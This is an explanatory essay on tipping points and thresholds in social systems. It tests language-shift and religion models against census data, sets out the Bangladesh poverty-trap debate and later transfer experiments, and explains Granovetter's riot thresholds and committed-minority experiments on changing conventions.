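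Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism*, tested how strongly population data support a difference in status between two languages. Earlier researchers had mostly used least squares, which gives one best value for each parameter and no range of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues instead compared a model in which two languages have equal status with one in which they differ. For Welsh and English from 1901 to 2001, the data were only 2.8 times as probable under unequal status as under equal status, and for Gaelic and English 2.7 times. Few historians would doubt that English had the higher status in Wales in 1901, so ratios this small mean that population curves are a poor way to measure status. Yang and colleagues also found that including bilinguals in the model slows the shift from Welsh to English.

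### Welsh after the model's data end

Abrams and Strogatz fitted their curve for Wales to census counts that end in 1991, so it can be checked against later counts. The second column starts from 50 per cent in 1901 and uses the values that Isern and Fort report for that curve.

| Year | Share able to speak Welsh, fitted curve | Share in the census |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 18% | 19% |
| 2001 | 17% | 21% |
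| 2011 | 15% | 19% |
| 2021 | 14% | 18% |

The curve passes close to the last point it was fitted to and then falls below every later one. The share of Welsh speakers has fallen by about one percentage point since 1991, while the curve predicts a fall of about four. Most of the difference arose in the 1990s, when the share rose, which the fitted equation cannot produce while Welsh is above 3 per cent. Since 2001 the census share has fallen by about as much as the curve predicts. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language data from the Annual Population Survey* gives the number of speakers as 582,400 in 2001, 562,000 in 2011 and 538,300 in 2021.

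Isern and Fort credit the recovery to language policies that began in the 1970s. In the model, these policies would have raised the status of Welsh, but the status it needs depends on a. With a = 0.92, the value fitted to Wales, a status of 0.47 instead of 0.43 would be enough to hold Welsh at 18 per cent, and the language would return there after small disturbances. With a = 1.31, the average of all regions, it would need 0.62, and even then any small loss would grow. The model can therefore be used to argue for either modest, steady help or a large and urgent effort, and the fitted data are not enough to tell which is right.

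The Annual Population Survey, unlike the census, shows a rise in the share of people who can speak Welsh. It estimated that 27.3 per cent of people aged three and over, about 843,700, could do so in the year to March 2026, up from 25.2 per cent in the year to March 2010. The Welsh Government warns against comparing the two sources. The census is compulsory and people fill it in themselves, while the survey is voluntary and uses interviewers, and people are more likely to say that they speak Welsh over the telephone than face to face. The survey switched to the telephone in March 2020 and brought back some face-to-face interviews in autumn 2023, so a change of a few percentage points in either direction may come from the method. An equation fitted to census figures has to be tested against census figures, and the next census is due in 2031.

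The trend is worse among children, who matter most for the future. Diari de la Llengua's *Cau el percentatge de nens que saben gal·lès* (2026) reports that, in the survey, the share of 3- to 15-year-olds who speak Welsh fell from 59 per cent in March 2019 to 48 per cent in June 2026. The changes in interviewing may also explain some of this fall.

On 1 December 2026 ministers opened a consultation on a new strategy, *Miliwn a Mwy*. Nation.Cymru's *Half of Year 1 pupils could be taught in Welsh by 2050* (2026) lists its targets as at least a million speakers (about a third of the present population) and at least half of Year 1 pupils in Welsh-medium schools by 2050. The Abrams–Strogatz equation has no term for this kind of policy. Schools create speakers directly, whatever the status of the language and however few people already speak it. If the equation included a steady inflow of new speakers,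 zero would no longer be a fixed point, so extinction would not be an absorbing state while the schools continued.

National figures can also hide a threshold, if there is one. Warburton (2026), in *Welsh language policy should focus on Y Fro Gymraeg*, argues that the situation is much worse than the national figures suggest and that policy should concentrate on the areas where Welsh is the everyday language. Patriarca and Heinsalu's simulations give a reason to take this seriously, since in them a compact community can survive where a scattered one of the same size cannot. In the survey, the share of speakers was 76.9 per cent in Gwynedd and 11.9 per cent in Blaenau Gwent. If a threshold exists, following many such districts over several censuses should reveal it. After allowing for migration, districts that start below the threshold should lose speakers, while those that start above it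 should hold steady or gain. Differences between the districts in schooling and employment would make this hard to establish.

### The same equation for religion

Abrams and colleagues later applied the equation to religious affiliation. Here x is the share of people with no affiliation, and u, the perceived usefulness of having none, replaces status. They used 85 series of census figures, each with at least five points, from Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They gave each series its own u and starting share but used the same c and a for all of them.

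The error was smallest near a = 1, in a broad dip, and they settled on exactly 1. The equation then simplifies to

dx/dt = cx(1 − x)(2u − 1),

the logistic equation. It has no threshold and no bistability. If u is above one half, everyone ends up unaffiliated, whatever the starting share. The fitted u was 0.56 for the Netherlands, 0.58 for Vienna, 0.63 for Åland in Finland and 0.70 for the Swiss canton of Schwyz. Abrams and colleagues concluded that religion was heading towards extinction in these societies, and that nearly 70 per cent of the Dutch would be unaffiliated by the middle of the century.

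Abrams, Yaple and Wiener recognised that a logistic curve would be the obvious guess without any theory, and argued that their theory gives a reason for it. But the broad dip in the fitting error doesn't exclude values of a that lead to different outcomes. With u = 0.56 and a = 0.9, the religious would level off at 8 per cent, and with a = 0.8 at 23 per cent. With a = 1.1, the unaffiliated would shrink whenever they were below 8 per cent, so they could not have grown from the tiny groups of the nineteenth century. The usefulness u has no independent measure. When a is 1, only the product c(2u − 1) affects the curve, so doubling c and changing the Dutch u from 0.56 to 0.53 would give the same curve.

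Abrams and colleagues tested whether it matters that their model assumes everyone influences everyone. They simulated two cliques with a hundred times as many links within each as between them. One group still took over, but later. This supports using the simple equation for divided societies, as long as its rules for switching are right.

In *An improved mathematical model of social group competition*, Breslavsky (2011) changed those rules by assuming that members of a small group do more for one another than members of a large one, so a group becomes less useful to each member as it grows. Two versions of his equation fit the Dutch data about as well as the logistic curve. The religious share of the population levels off at 27 per cent in one version and 15 per cent in the other.

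Later figures can distinguish these three curves. Nearly half of the Dutch were unaffiliated when Abrams and colleagues wrote, and Statistics Netherlands put the share at 58 per cent in 2021. A rise from 48 to 58 per cent takes about 17 years on the logistic curve, and 34 and 51 years on Breslavsky's two curves. The actual rise took little more than a decade, which is strong evidence against both of his curves. This does not refute his idea, because he found other suitable parameter values "without any difficulty".

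Elsewhere the logistic curve fits less well. If u is constant, the odds of being unaffiliated (the share with no religion divided by the rest) must grow by the same factor every decade. In Australia's censuses the share with no religion was 15.5 per cent in 2001, 22.3 per cent in 2011 and 38.9 per cent in 2021, so the odds grew by 56 per cent in the first decade and 122 per cent in the second. Part of the faster growth may come from the 2016 census form, which moved "No religion" to the top of the list of answers. In New Zealand the share rose from 41.9 per cent in 2013 to 48.2 per cent in 2018 and 51.6 per cent in 2023, so the growth of the odds slowed from 29 per cent in the first five years to 15 per cent in the next five.

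Abrams and colleagues had warned that perceived usefulness might change abruptly, and such changes could explain both countries. But if u can be changed to fit any data, the equation cannot forecast anything. The United States, which they mentioned as a country where non-affiliation was growing rapidly, is also hard for the model to explain. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, the unaffiliated rose from 16 per cent of adults in 2007 to about 30 per cent in 2020, then stayed near that level until at least 2024. With a = 1 and a constant u, the equation has no resting point between 0 and 100 per cent, so it cannot level off at 30 per cent.

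## Poverty traps and the search for a threshold

Economists can test for a threshold in poverty more directly than anyone can in language decline, because aid organisations give livestock or money to poor households and sometimes choose the recipients at random. If poverty is an attractor, the benefit of a small gift should fade, but a gift that takes a household past the threshold should leave it permanently better off.

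In *Poverty Traps*, Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues use the term "poverty trap" only where a household has at least two equilibria and the lower one is absolute poverty. Other economists also apply it to a household whose only equilibrium is a poor one. The distinction matters for policy because one large transfer can permanently help a household with two equilibria, but a household with a single poor equilibrium needs regular support.

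### The S-shaped curve

The usual theory goes back to a 1993 paper by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Andrew Newman. In its simplest form, a villager can do casual labour without equipment, or run a business that pays better but needs an expensive asset that must be bought whole, such as a cow. She cannot borrow enough to buy a cow, and casual work pays too little and too irregularly for her to save up for one. She stays poor because she started poor, even if she would run the business as well as her richer neighbours.

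Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, write a household's assets in the next period as

K′ = sA·f(K) + (1 − δ)K.

Here K is the current value of the household's productive assets, f(K) describes how output depends on them, A is the household's productivity, s is the share of output it saves, and δ is the share of its assets lost to wear.

This equation describes change in discrete steps, so a fixed point is a value of K at which K′ equals K. On a graph with K on the horizontal axis and K′ on the vertical, the fixed points lie where the curve meets the 45-degree line. Assets grow where the curve is above the line and shrink where it is below. A crossing from above to below as K rises is an attractor, because households slightly poorer than that gain assets and households slightly richer lose them. A crossing from below to above is a threshold.

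When each extra asset adds less than the one before, the curve flattens and crosses the line only once above zero. When returns rise steeply over some range, as they might once a household can afford a cow, the curve can be S-shaped and cross the line three times, first at an attractor, then at a threshold, then at another attractor.

As with Heckman's urns, a single survey cannot show whether a threshold or lasting differences in ability separate the rich villagers from the poor. To find out, someone has to give poor households more assets and see whether they fall back.

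### Cows in Bangladesh

BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, gives the poorest women in a village a productive asset, training and temporary income support. Balboni and colleagues followed over 6,000 extremely poor households for up to 11 years, starting in 2007. That year BRAC offered the programme in the areas served by 20 randomly chosen branch offices, and it extended the offer to the areas served by the other 20 after the 2011 survey. The women could choose from several asset bundles worth about 9,000 taka (490 dollars, adjusted for local prices), and 91 per cent chose a cow.

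The distribution of wealth in these villages had two peaks, one near 280 taka and one near 650,000, with hardly any households between them. The gift of a cow moved more than 3,000 households into this gap. When Balboni and colleagues plotted recipients' assets in 2011 against their assets just after the transfer, the curve crossed the 45-degree line from below at 9,309 taka, about 300 more than the value of the median cow. About two thirds of recipients started above that threshold. On the team's logarithmic scale, recipients above it gained 16 per cent on average over the four years, and those below it lost 14 per cent.

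Balboni and colleagues think a cow is profitable only if its owner has other assets to use with it, such as a cart. A cart, which cost about 300 taka, lets its owner sell milk in a distant market. Without one, a woman may earn too little to keep the cow healthy, and may then sell it and go back to casual labour.

The groups continued to diverge, and by 2018 the gap in assets between them had widened by about 10,700 taka, slightly more than the price of a cow. Relative to the difference at the start, households above the threshold consumed about 2,300 taka a year less than the others after two years, but about 3,500 more after 11 years. Someone who stopped measuring after four years would have concluded that the households below the threshold were living better.

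BRAC chose at random which areas got cows, but not what each woman already owned, so women with carts may have differed in other ways. Balboni and colleagues checked this in the control villages, where households that a cow would have put above the threshold gained assets no faster than the rest. They also estimated separate thresholds for different groups of women and found that those with some schooling or higher savings needed fewer assets to escape. Among women who started with the same assets, those above their own group's threshold gained and the others lost. This comparison is weaker evidence for thresholds than it looks, because a woman with schooling would also do better if there were no thresholds and each woman had her own attractor.

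In the team's model, 90 per cent of the women would do best by specialising in livestock if they had as much capital as the middle and upper classes. Only 1 per cent did so before the programme. The gain would be about 16 million dollars a year, while bringing everyone to the threshold would have a one-off cost of about 1 million dollars.

### Zeros, logarithms and the price of cows

Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026) tried to reproduce this result in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, applying the analysis to seven similar programmes in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh. The curve did not convincingly cross the 45-degree line from below in any of them. It lay wholly above the line in Peru and Bangladesh and wholly below it in Ghana and India. In Ethiopia, Honduras and Pakistan it crossed from above, as it would at a single attractor.

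Karlan and colleagues also used a test by the economists Raj Arunachalam and Ajay Shenoy that looks only at whether each household's assets grew. Without a trap, the share of households whose assets grow should fall steadily as initial wealth rises. If there is a trap, that share should jump at the threshold. Karlan and colleagues found no jump in the seven programmes, but they caution that the samples may be too noisy to reveal a threshold, or that the transfers may not have brought anyone near it.

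They did find a jump in the original Bangladesh data, but they dispute its cause. They also dispute the S-shaped curve, which depends on how one treats households with no assets. Four years after the transfer, 8.4 per cent of households reported none. Because zero has no logarithm, Balboni and colleagues divided assets by 1,000 taka and added 1 before taking logarithms.

Suppose ten households each own 10,000 taka after the transfer. Four years later, nine of them own 12,000 taka and one owns nothing.

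| Scale for assets x | Average at the start | Average four years later |
|---|---|---|
| x, in taka | 10,000 | 10,800 |
| log(x/10,000 + 1) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| log(x/1,000 + 1) | 2.40 | 2.31 |
| log(x + 1) | 9.21 | 8.45 |

The average rises on the first two scales and falls on the others, because a total loss counts for more as the divisor shrinks. Karlan and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. The curve lay entirely above the 45-degree line in taka and with a divisor of 10,000, and entirely below it with a divisor of 1. It crossed the line only with a divisor close to the one in the original paper. They estimated from two other surveys that even a very poor rural household owns tools worth about 100 taka. With a divisor of 100, the curve did not cross the line.

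Whether a household's assets grew does not depend on the scale used to measure them. About 55 per cent of households just below the threshold had more assets four years later, compared with about 75 per cent of those just above it. The gap is real, but more than half of the households expected to lose assets gained them. If there are thresholds, they must differ a great deal from one household to another.

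Karlan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to geography. Balboni and colleagues valued each gift at the median price of a cow in the local branch's area, and that price varied. Nearly half the households lived where the price alone exceeded 9,309 taka, so they counted as above the threshold even if they owned nothing else. Of the 1,549 households that reported no assets before the transfer, 769 fell above the threshold and 780 below, entirely because of where they lived.

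The areas with cheap and expensive cows also differed in other ways. Six of the eight areas with cheap cows lie close together in the north, in a poor region where rivers often wash land away. Of the households below the threshold, 83 per cent lived in areas affected by river erosion, compared with 46 per cent of those above it. When Karlan and colleagues plotted the areas with cheap and expensive cows separately, the steep part of the curve disappeared. When they used both local prices and a household's position relative to the threshold to predict the value of its cows after 11 years, the estimated effect of being above the threshold fell from about 2,200 taka to about 400. The difference between areas was about 2,300 taka.

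Their estimate for total assets is much less clear. When they allowed for prices, the estimated effect of being above the threshold rose to about 14,800 taka, but the margin of error was wide enough to include both no effect and an effect larger than the original estimate. The result for total assets is also sensitive to three households that owned no land at the start and reported land worth 2 to 5 million taka in 2018. Leaving them out cuts the original long-run gap in assets by more than half, although the gap in consumption remains. Karlan and colleagues do not claim to have disproved asset-based traps. They complain in their abstract that "far more papers assume such thresholds than empirically demonstrate them".

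### The original team's reply

The original team answered an earlier draft in May 2026 with a note, *Why do people stay poor?*, that shares its main title with the article. In it, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) concede that the curve's position depends on the scale, but argue that this is to be expected when households differ. A curve in taka describes a household of average productivity, and a curve in logarithms describes the median household. A few very productive households can lift the average above the 45-degree line while the typical household is stuck.

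They support this with a short proof, which assumes that productivity is unrelated to present wealth and that its logarithm is distributed symmetrically. The proof uses the logarithm of a household's new savings, which are always positive in the proof, rather than of its total assets. It therefore leaves out the households that lost everything, which are mostly what the dispute about logarithms concerns. The team also tried a different way of handling zeros, assuming that every household owned at least the cheapest asset that any poor household in its subdistrict owned, and the curve again crossed the line from below. Two reasonable guesses about unrecorded tools worth a few taka thus lead to opposite conclusions.

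They argue more broadly that an S-shaped average curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trap. If less able people are mostly poor and abler people mostly better off, the average can be S-shaped even though each household has only one attractor. Conversely, the average can hide a trap that some households are in if enough others succeed. The team therefore puts more weight on what happens after a random transfer, using control villages to show what would have happened without it. They say the other seven data sets lack such control areas.

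The two teams disagree about the control villages, where Balboni and colleagues had found no difference in growth between households above and below the hypothetical threshold. Karlan and colleagues found that poor control households gained more, mostly in land, where cows were expensive. Balboni and colleagues measured growth in logarithms, while Karlan and colleagues measured it in taka. This probably explains much of the contradiction, since a few large land purchases can raise an average in taka without affecting most households.

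Balboni and colleagues also object that a trap may exist in one kind of area and not in another, and that the test of whether assets grew rejects a single attractor in both. The test does so when Karlan and colleagues sort households into ten groups of equal size. When they use wealth brackets of equal width, it no longer rejects a single attractor in either kind of area, with p-values between 0.13 and 0.99. They also find no lasting divergence around the jumps that the ten groups suggested.

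In October the original team added another argument in *A note on the identification of poverty traps* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2026). They point out that households move away from a threshold, so ordinary surveys find few of them near it. They say they solved this by looking for the threshold in the empty stretch between the two peaks of the wealth distribution and using the cows to move households there. They conclude that their finding of a trap survives the criticisms.

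Karlan and colleagues had already noted that the two peaks appear when wealth is plotted on a logarithmic scale but not when it is plotted in taka. The peaks also do not match the two attractors on the original curve, which David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, reads as about 410 and 800 dollars, or some 7,600 and 14,800 taka. The peaks are at 280 and 650,000 taka, so households that settled at the attractors would be in the empty stretch between the peaks. Balboni and colleagues can reply that their curve covers only households with less than about 19,000 taka and that successful ones may go on to buy land. But the empty stretch is then weak evidence of where in that range a threshold lies.

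McKenzie instead argues in the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that even the upper attractor is a life of poverty, so the model at most explains why some poor people are slightly less poor than others. In 2014, he and Aart Kraay reviewed the evidence on poverty traps and found the best cases among herders in remote parts of Ethiopia and Kenya, who had little to invest in except cattle. Elsewhere people can choose among many activities that need different amounts of money, so returns rise more smoothly with investment. He thinks the Bangladeshi women are poor mainly because they have almost no schooling and live in the wrong place, and that economists might do better to study "buses and plane tickets" than cows.

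### Half a transfer in Egypt

Both sides of the dispute compare women who happened to own different amounts. In *How Big Does a "Big Push" Need to Be?*, Assaad, Osman and colleagues (2026) instead randomised the amount, in a study of 3,469 poor households in 435 clusters in southern Egypt. Some clusters received assets worth 11,000 Egyptian pounds per household (about 700 dollars), others half as much, and others nothing. Most recipients chose goats or sheep. The households given half also received less cash support and fewer home visits.

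After 40 months, both groups were better off than the control group:

| Outcome per household, in Egyptian pounds | Control average | Gain from half transfer | Gain from full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 6,654 | 8,156 | 13,161 |
| Consumption per month | 5,514 | 276 | 240 |

To look for a trap, Assaad and colleagues compared households that had owned similar amounts before the transfers. At the prices of the final survey, the half transfer was worth 5,821 pounds and the full transfer 11,642. If a threshold lay between those two amounts for households that started with nothing, the half-transfer group should have lost assets afterwards and the full-transfer group should have gained. Instead, the half-transfer group rose from 5,821 pounds to about 9,400, while the full-transfer group fell from 11,642 to about 11,200. The gap between them shrank by more than two thirds, as it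 would if both groups were approaching one attractor.

The team repeated the comparison for five groups of households that had owned something. Growth after the transfer was slower for households given the full amount in four groups, and about the same in the fifth. If the team had given everyone the same transfer and compared richer recipients with poorer ones, as the Bangladesh study did, they would have seen the richer ones grow faster and might have inferred a trap.

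The test covers only the range between the two transfers. A cow cost about 27,500 pounds, more than twice the full transfer, so a threshold at the price of a cow would lie outside that range. But households in both transfer groups ended up with more cows and buffaloes than the control group, although the programme had given them none. At least some of them could move up from goats to cattle, which the theory rules out when it says that poor households are trapped because they can't buy part of a cow.

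A light programme did worse in rural Ethiopia. It brought modest gains in savings and livestock income but no lasting improvement in consumption or food security, according to *Can simpler cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver* (International Food Policy Research Institute, 2026). This result is consistent with a threshold that the transfer was too small to lift households over, but also with a single attractor, where the effect of any transfer eventually fades.

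### How an average can hide a trap

Jee's *Escaping the Poverty Trap* finds more support for the existence of traps. It pools data from 27 randomised programmes in 17 countries, which gave more than 50 million dollars to 75,000 households. Jee used the transfers to estimate how output rises with assets, and households' income histories to estimate how much people of different ability consume, then combined these estimates into a curve for each type of household. In 60 per cent of the studies, the curve for the average household had more than one equilibrium, but on average only about 25 per cent of the households in a study were trapped. Able people escaped regardless of what they started with, some of the least productive fell back after any transfer, and others cut their consumption to save for a large purchase.

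Jee's thresholds are close to the prices of plausible assets. The threshold is $547 in Bangladesh, where a cow cost $488, and $974 in Kenya, where a metal roof cost $774. His method relies on the strong assumptions that ability multiplies output by the same factor at every level of wealth, and that ability can be inferred from income histories well enough to separate it from luck. Assaad and colleagues object that his method still compares households with different assets, a comparison that would have misled them in Egypt.

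Karlan and colleagues look at averaged curves, while Jee tries to reconstruct individual ones, so the two can disagree even about the same households. Suppose each household has its own asset threshold. Assets below the threshold move to 1 by the next survey, and assets above it move to 5. The thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 6 and are unrelated to households' initial assets.

Two thirds of the households have thresholds between 1 and 5. Each of these has two attractors, since it stays at 1 or 5 if it is already there. Households with thresholds below 1 always end at 5, and those with thresholds above 5 always end at 1.

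Now take all the households that own x. The share with thresholds below x is x/6, and these move to 5 while the rest move to 1. Their average at the next survey is

5(x/6) + 1(1 − x/6) = 1 + 2x/3.

The average is a straight line that crosses the 45-degree line once, from above, at x = 3. An economist who saw only this average would report a single attractor at 3, where no household ever settles, and would miss the traps that two thirds of the population face.

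A second follow-up of the same households would correct the mistake. If every household followed the line 1 + 2x/3, those starting at 2 would all move to 2.33, then to 2.56, and onwards towards 3. With separate thresholds, a third of them jump to 5 and the others drop to 1. Their average is also 2.33 at the first follow-up, but it stays there, because each household remains at 1 or 5.

Following households is not enough to exclude lasting differences, however. Suppose that nobody has a threshold, that able households always go to 5 and the others to 1, and that able people tend to own more, so that a share x/6 of the households with assets x are able. Every survey would then look exactly as it does with thresholds. Only a transfer given at random can separate the two cases. Take households that have settled at 1, with thresholds spread evenly from 1 to 6, and give some of them 1 or 2 units:

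| Transfer | Share that end at 5 | Average assets afterwards | Average change after the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.6 | −0.4 |

If nobody had a threshold, all of them would return to 1.

The table also shows a weakness in the main Egyptian test. Four fifths of these households have a trap, yet the group with the larger transfer loses more on average after the gift, so a comparison of average growth would count against a trap. The lasting gain is also proportional to the transfer, at 0.8 per unit, which could easily look like evidence that size doesn't matter. The share of households whose assets grow would reveal the traps, because it doubles from 20 to 40 per cent with the larger transfer. Assaad and colleagues also compared these shares and found that households with the full transfer were no more likely to gain than those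 with half. So thresholds spread out in this way do not explain their result, at least within the range they tested.

An experiment could settle the matter in Bangladesh by giving randomly chosen women in the same areas different amounts, some well below the price of a cow and some well above it. It would follow each woman for at least ten years and record the number of animals and carts as well as their value, so that the result did not depend on local prices or the use of logarithms. Karlan and colleagues would first measure whether a cow earns more than four smaller animals that together cost as much, which is simpler and has rarely been done. If it does not, a woman can build up a herd one goat at a time, and the price of a cow is not a threshold.

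## Committed minorities and the overturning of conventions

Economists test for poverty traps by giving households a push from outside. In a crowd or a community of speakers, a few members can provide the push, because what each person does depends on how many others do it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out the simplest case by assigning each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. This personal threshold is different from the boundary between two basins of attraction.

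### Two nearly identical crowds

A crowd of 100 people could have one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins because everyone else needs at least two people to riot first.

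Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Similarly, the fact that nearly everyone follows a custom doesn't show that nearly everyone approves of it, and its collapse within a year doesn't show that many people changed their minds.

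The crowd with one rioter is at a fixed point, but one more person joining on impulse is enough to dislodge it. The two people with thresholds of 2 then follow, and then everybody else. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to who happens to be present, and so more predictable. Granovetter's example suggests that this is because sooner or later a second person joins the riot, and both crowds end in the same way.

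Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions of personal thresholds, with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. If r is the share now rioting and F(r) is the share whose personal thresholds are at or below r, then F(r) is the share rioting at the next step. With a standard deviation of 10, this rule has one attractor with about one rioter, another with nearly 100, and a boundary between them at about 14 (assuming that people go home when too few others remain). A larger standard deviation means more people with very low personal thresholds, which moves the calm attractor and the boundary closer together. They meet in a fold when the standard deviation is about 12.2 and six people are rioting. Above that standard deviation, nearly everyone riots, although the average personal threshold is still 25.

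Chance can also produce different outcomes in two cities whose people are alike. Suppose that in each city 1 per cent of people have each personal threshold from 0 to 99, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. In about 37 per cent of crowds, nobody will have a threshold of 0, so nobody will riot. In another 14 per cent, one person will have a threshold of 0 but nobody will have a threshold of 1, so that person will riot alone. About half of all crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, and an observer who compared one crowd from each city might look for a difference between their people that does not exist.

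### How a small group removes the majority's attractor

Everyone in Granovetter's crowd responds to the others, except people with thresholds of 0 or 100 per cent. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) studied a population in which everyone initially holds opinion B except a few who hold A and never change. Pairs meet at random and one person voices an opinion. A listener who does not hold that opinion adds it to their own. If the listener already holds it, both people drop the other opinion.

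Without committed members, agreement on B is both an attractor and an absorbing state. The majority soon wins back a stray supporter of A, and once nobody voices A, nobody can pick it up. Committed members keep voicing A, so the agreement is no longer absorbing, but an attractor close to it survives until they make up 9.8 per cent of the population. At that share, the attractor meets the threshold and vanishes while 65 per cent of people still hold only B, and everyone then converts to A.

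In a finite population, a committed minority below the critical share also wins eventually, by chance. The average time to conversion grows exponentially with the number of people below the critical share, but only logarithmically above it. A minority of 8 per cent might therefore convert a small club in a reasonable time, but it would practically never convert a city.

Marvel, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Encouraging moderation*, used simpler rules, under which the fold can be found by hand. Strogatz was one of the team. An extremist who talks to an opposing extremist turns that person into a moderate, and one who talks to a moderate wins a convert. Moderates persuade nobody. If p is the share committed to A, and a, b and m are the shares of uncommitted A supporters, B supporters and moderates, then

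da/dt = (p + a)m − ab

db/dt = bm − (p + a)b.

If B has any supporters, their number is steady only when m = p + a, so that B gains as many moderates as it loses members to A's side. Putting this into the other equation, and using the fact that all the shares add up to 1, gives

3a² + (4p − 1)a + p² = 0.

For small p this quadratic has two solutions, an attractor and an unstable point on the boundary of its basin. They merge when 4p² − 8p + 1 = 0, at p = 1 − √3/2, or 13.4 per cent.

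| Committed to A | Share holding B at the attractor | Share holding B at the unstable point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 5% | 89% | 37% |
| 10% | 76% | 44% |
| 13% | 64% | 52% |
| 13.4% | 58% (merged) | 58% (merged) |

Once everyone has adopted A, the committed members can stop campaigning, because nobody is left to voice B. Establishing A requires a committed minority of 13.4 per cent, but maintaining it requires no committed members, which is an extreme form of hysteresis.

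The critical share differs between the two models because their rules differ. In Xie and colleagues' model, for example, two undecided people can settle on one opinion between themselves. Neither team estimated its rules from observations of people, and Marvel and colleagues acknowledge having no formal evidence that the dynamics occur in practice.

### Why moderates are hard to sustain

Marvel and colleagues asked how a society could keep a large group of moderates from suddenly collapsing. They tried seven changes to the model, and most of the obvious ones failed.

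Making moderates stubborn backfires because it lowers the critical share of committed A supporters. The share falls from 13.4 to 11.1 per cent if moderates resist half of the attempts to convert them, and to 7.5 per cent if they resist four fifths. Stubborn moderates deprive both sides of recruits, but B is weakened more because A has committed members whom nobody can convert. Moderates who try to convert others to moderation succeed only if they are very persuasive and remain so. With 10 per cent committed to A and moderates three times as persuasive as extremists, 85 per cent of people end up moderate. But B has died out by then, so if the moderates later become only as persuasive as the extremists, the committed members convert everyone to A.

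Organising an equally committed group for B does not produce many moderates either, as they never exceed about 21 per cent of the population. This version of the model has a cusp catastrophe, with the cusp point where each side has 20 per cent committed.

Of the seven, only a constant pressure, such as a media campaign, worked. It turns extremists into moderates without anyone having to persuade them in person. With 5 per cent committed to A, strengthening the campaign raises the moderates to 45 per cent of the population. Their share drops to 30 per cent when B collapses, then rises to 78 per cent by the time the campaign converts extremists at a rate of 1. But if the campaign stops after B has died out, everyone in the model ends up at A. *Engineering polarization* (2026) extends the model to groups that respond differently to the same media, and argues that promoting moderation is then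 less simple than Marvel and colleagues concluded.

### An experiment with names

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them at random into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired group members at random and showed both the same photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. Both earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Each player saw only their partner's answer and did not know their partner's identity or the size of the group.

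Centola and colleagues ran the groups in five pairs. In each pair, one group had a committed minority below 25 per cent and the other had one at or above it. Every group soon settled on one name. The committed minority, who were confederates of the researchers, then began to enter a different name and continued until the end.

| Committed minority | Groups | Share of other members using the new name at the end |
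|---|---|---|
| Below 25% (largest 21%) | 5 | 6% on average |
| 25% to 27% | 4 | 72% to 100% |
| 31% | 1 | 100% |

In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single confederate, and only the larger one succeeded. If the size of the minority did not matter, the chance that all five successes would fall in the five groups with larger minorities would be 1 in 252.

These results are better evidence for an attractor than anything in the studies of conflict or opinion. The researchers controlled the size of the push, and when it was small, people who had tried the new name went back to the old one, as they would if the old name were an attractor. They did not test for hysteresis, which would have meant withdrawing the confederates after a success to see whether the new name lasted.

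The team predicted the critical share from a model in which people use whichever name they have heard more often in their last 12 rounds as a listener. The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) explain that the figure of 12 came from an earlier experiment on the same website, and that the rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of players' choices. If C is the committed share and q is the chance of hearing the new name, then in a steady state

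q = C + (1 − C)P(q),

where P(q) is the probability that the new name makes up most of a person's last 12 names, with ties broken at random. For small C there is a solution at which few people have switched. It disappears in a fold at C = 24.2 per cent, the value that Centola and colleagues found by simulation.

The prediction could be this sharp because the design fixed everything on which it depends. Both names paid the same, nobody had used either for years, everyone was equally likely to meet everyone else, and the confederates never wavered. The same equation gives very different critical shares under other assumptions:

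| Rounds remembered | Value of a match on the old name, relative to the new | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equal | 11% |
| 12 | Equal | 24% |
| 100 | Equal | 40% |
| 12 | Half | 10% |
| 12 | Double | 43% |

Centola and colleagues write that a bias towards the established convention raises the critical share only marginally, but if people value the old name twice as much, the minority has to be nearly half the group. They also say that 25 per cent is not universal. Even in their own setting, under their model, trials this short can succeed with a minority anywhere between about 20 and 30 per cent, so the clean break between 21 and 25 per cent is partly luck.

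### When breaking the norm is costly

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, gave people a stake in the old norm and did not plant a committed minority. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 groups, mostly of 20 people, and repeatedly chose blue or green with a random partner. At first everyone earned more from blue. Participants then began to earn more from green, one by one in random order, until all did. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the group who chose the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

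If b is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers and p is the largest penalty, an ordinary participant does better by switching once the share of others who have switched exceeds

0.5 − 0.5(b/p).

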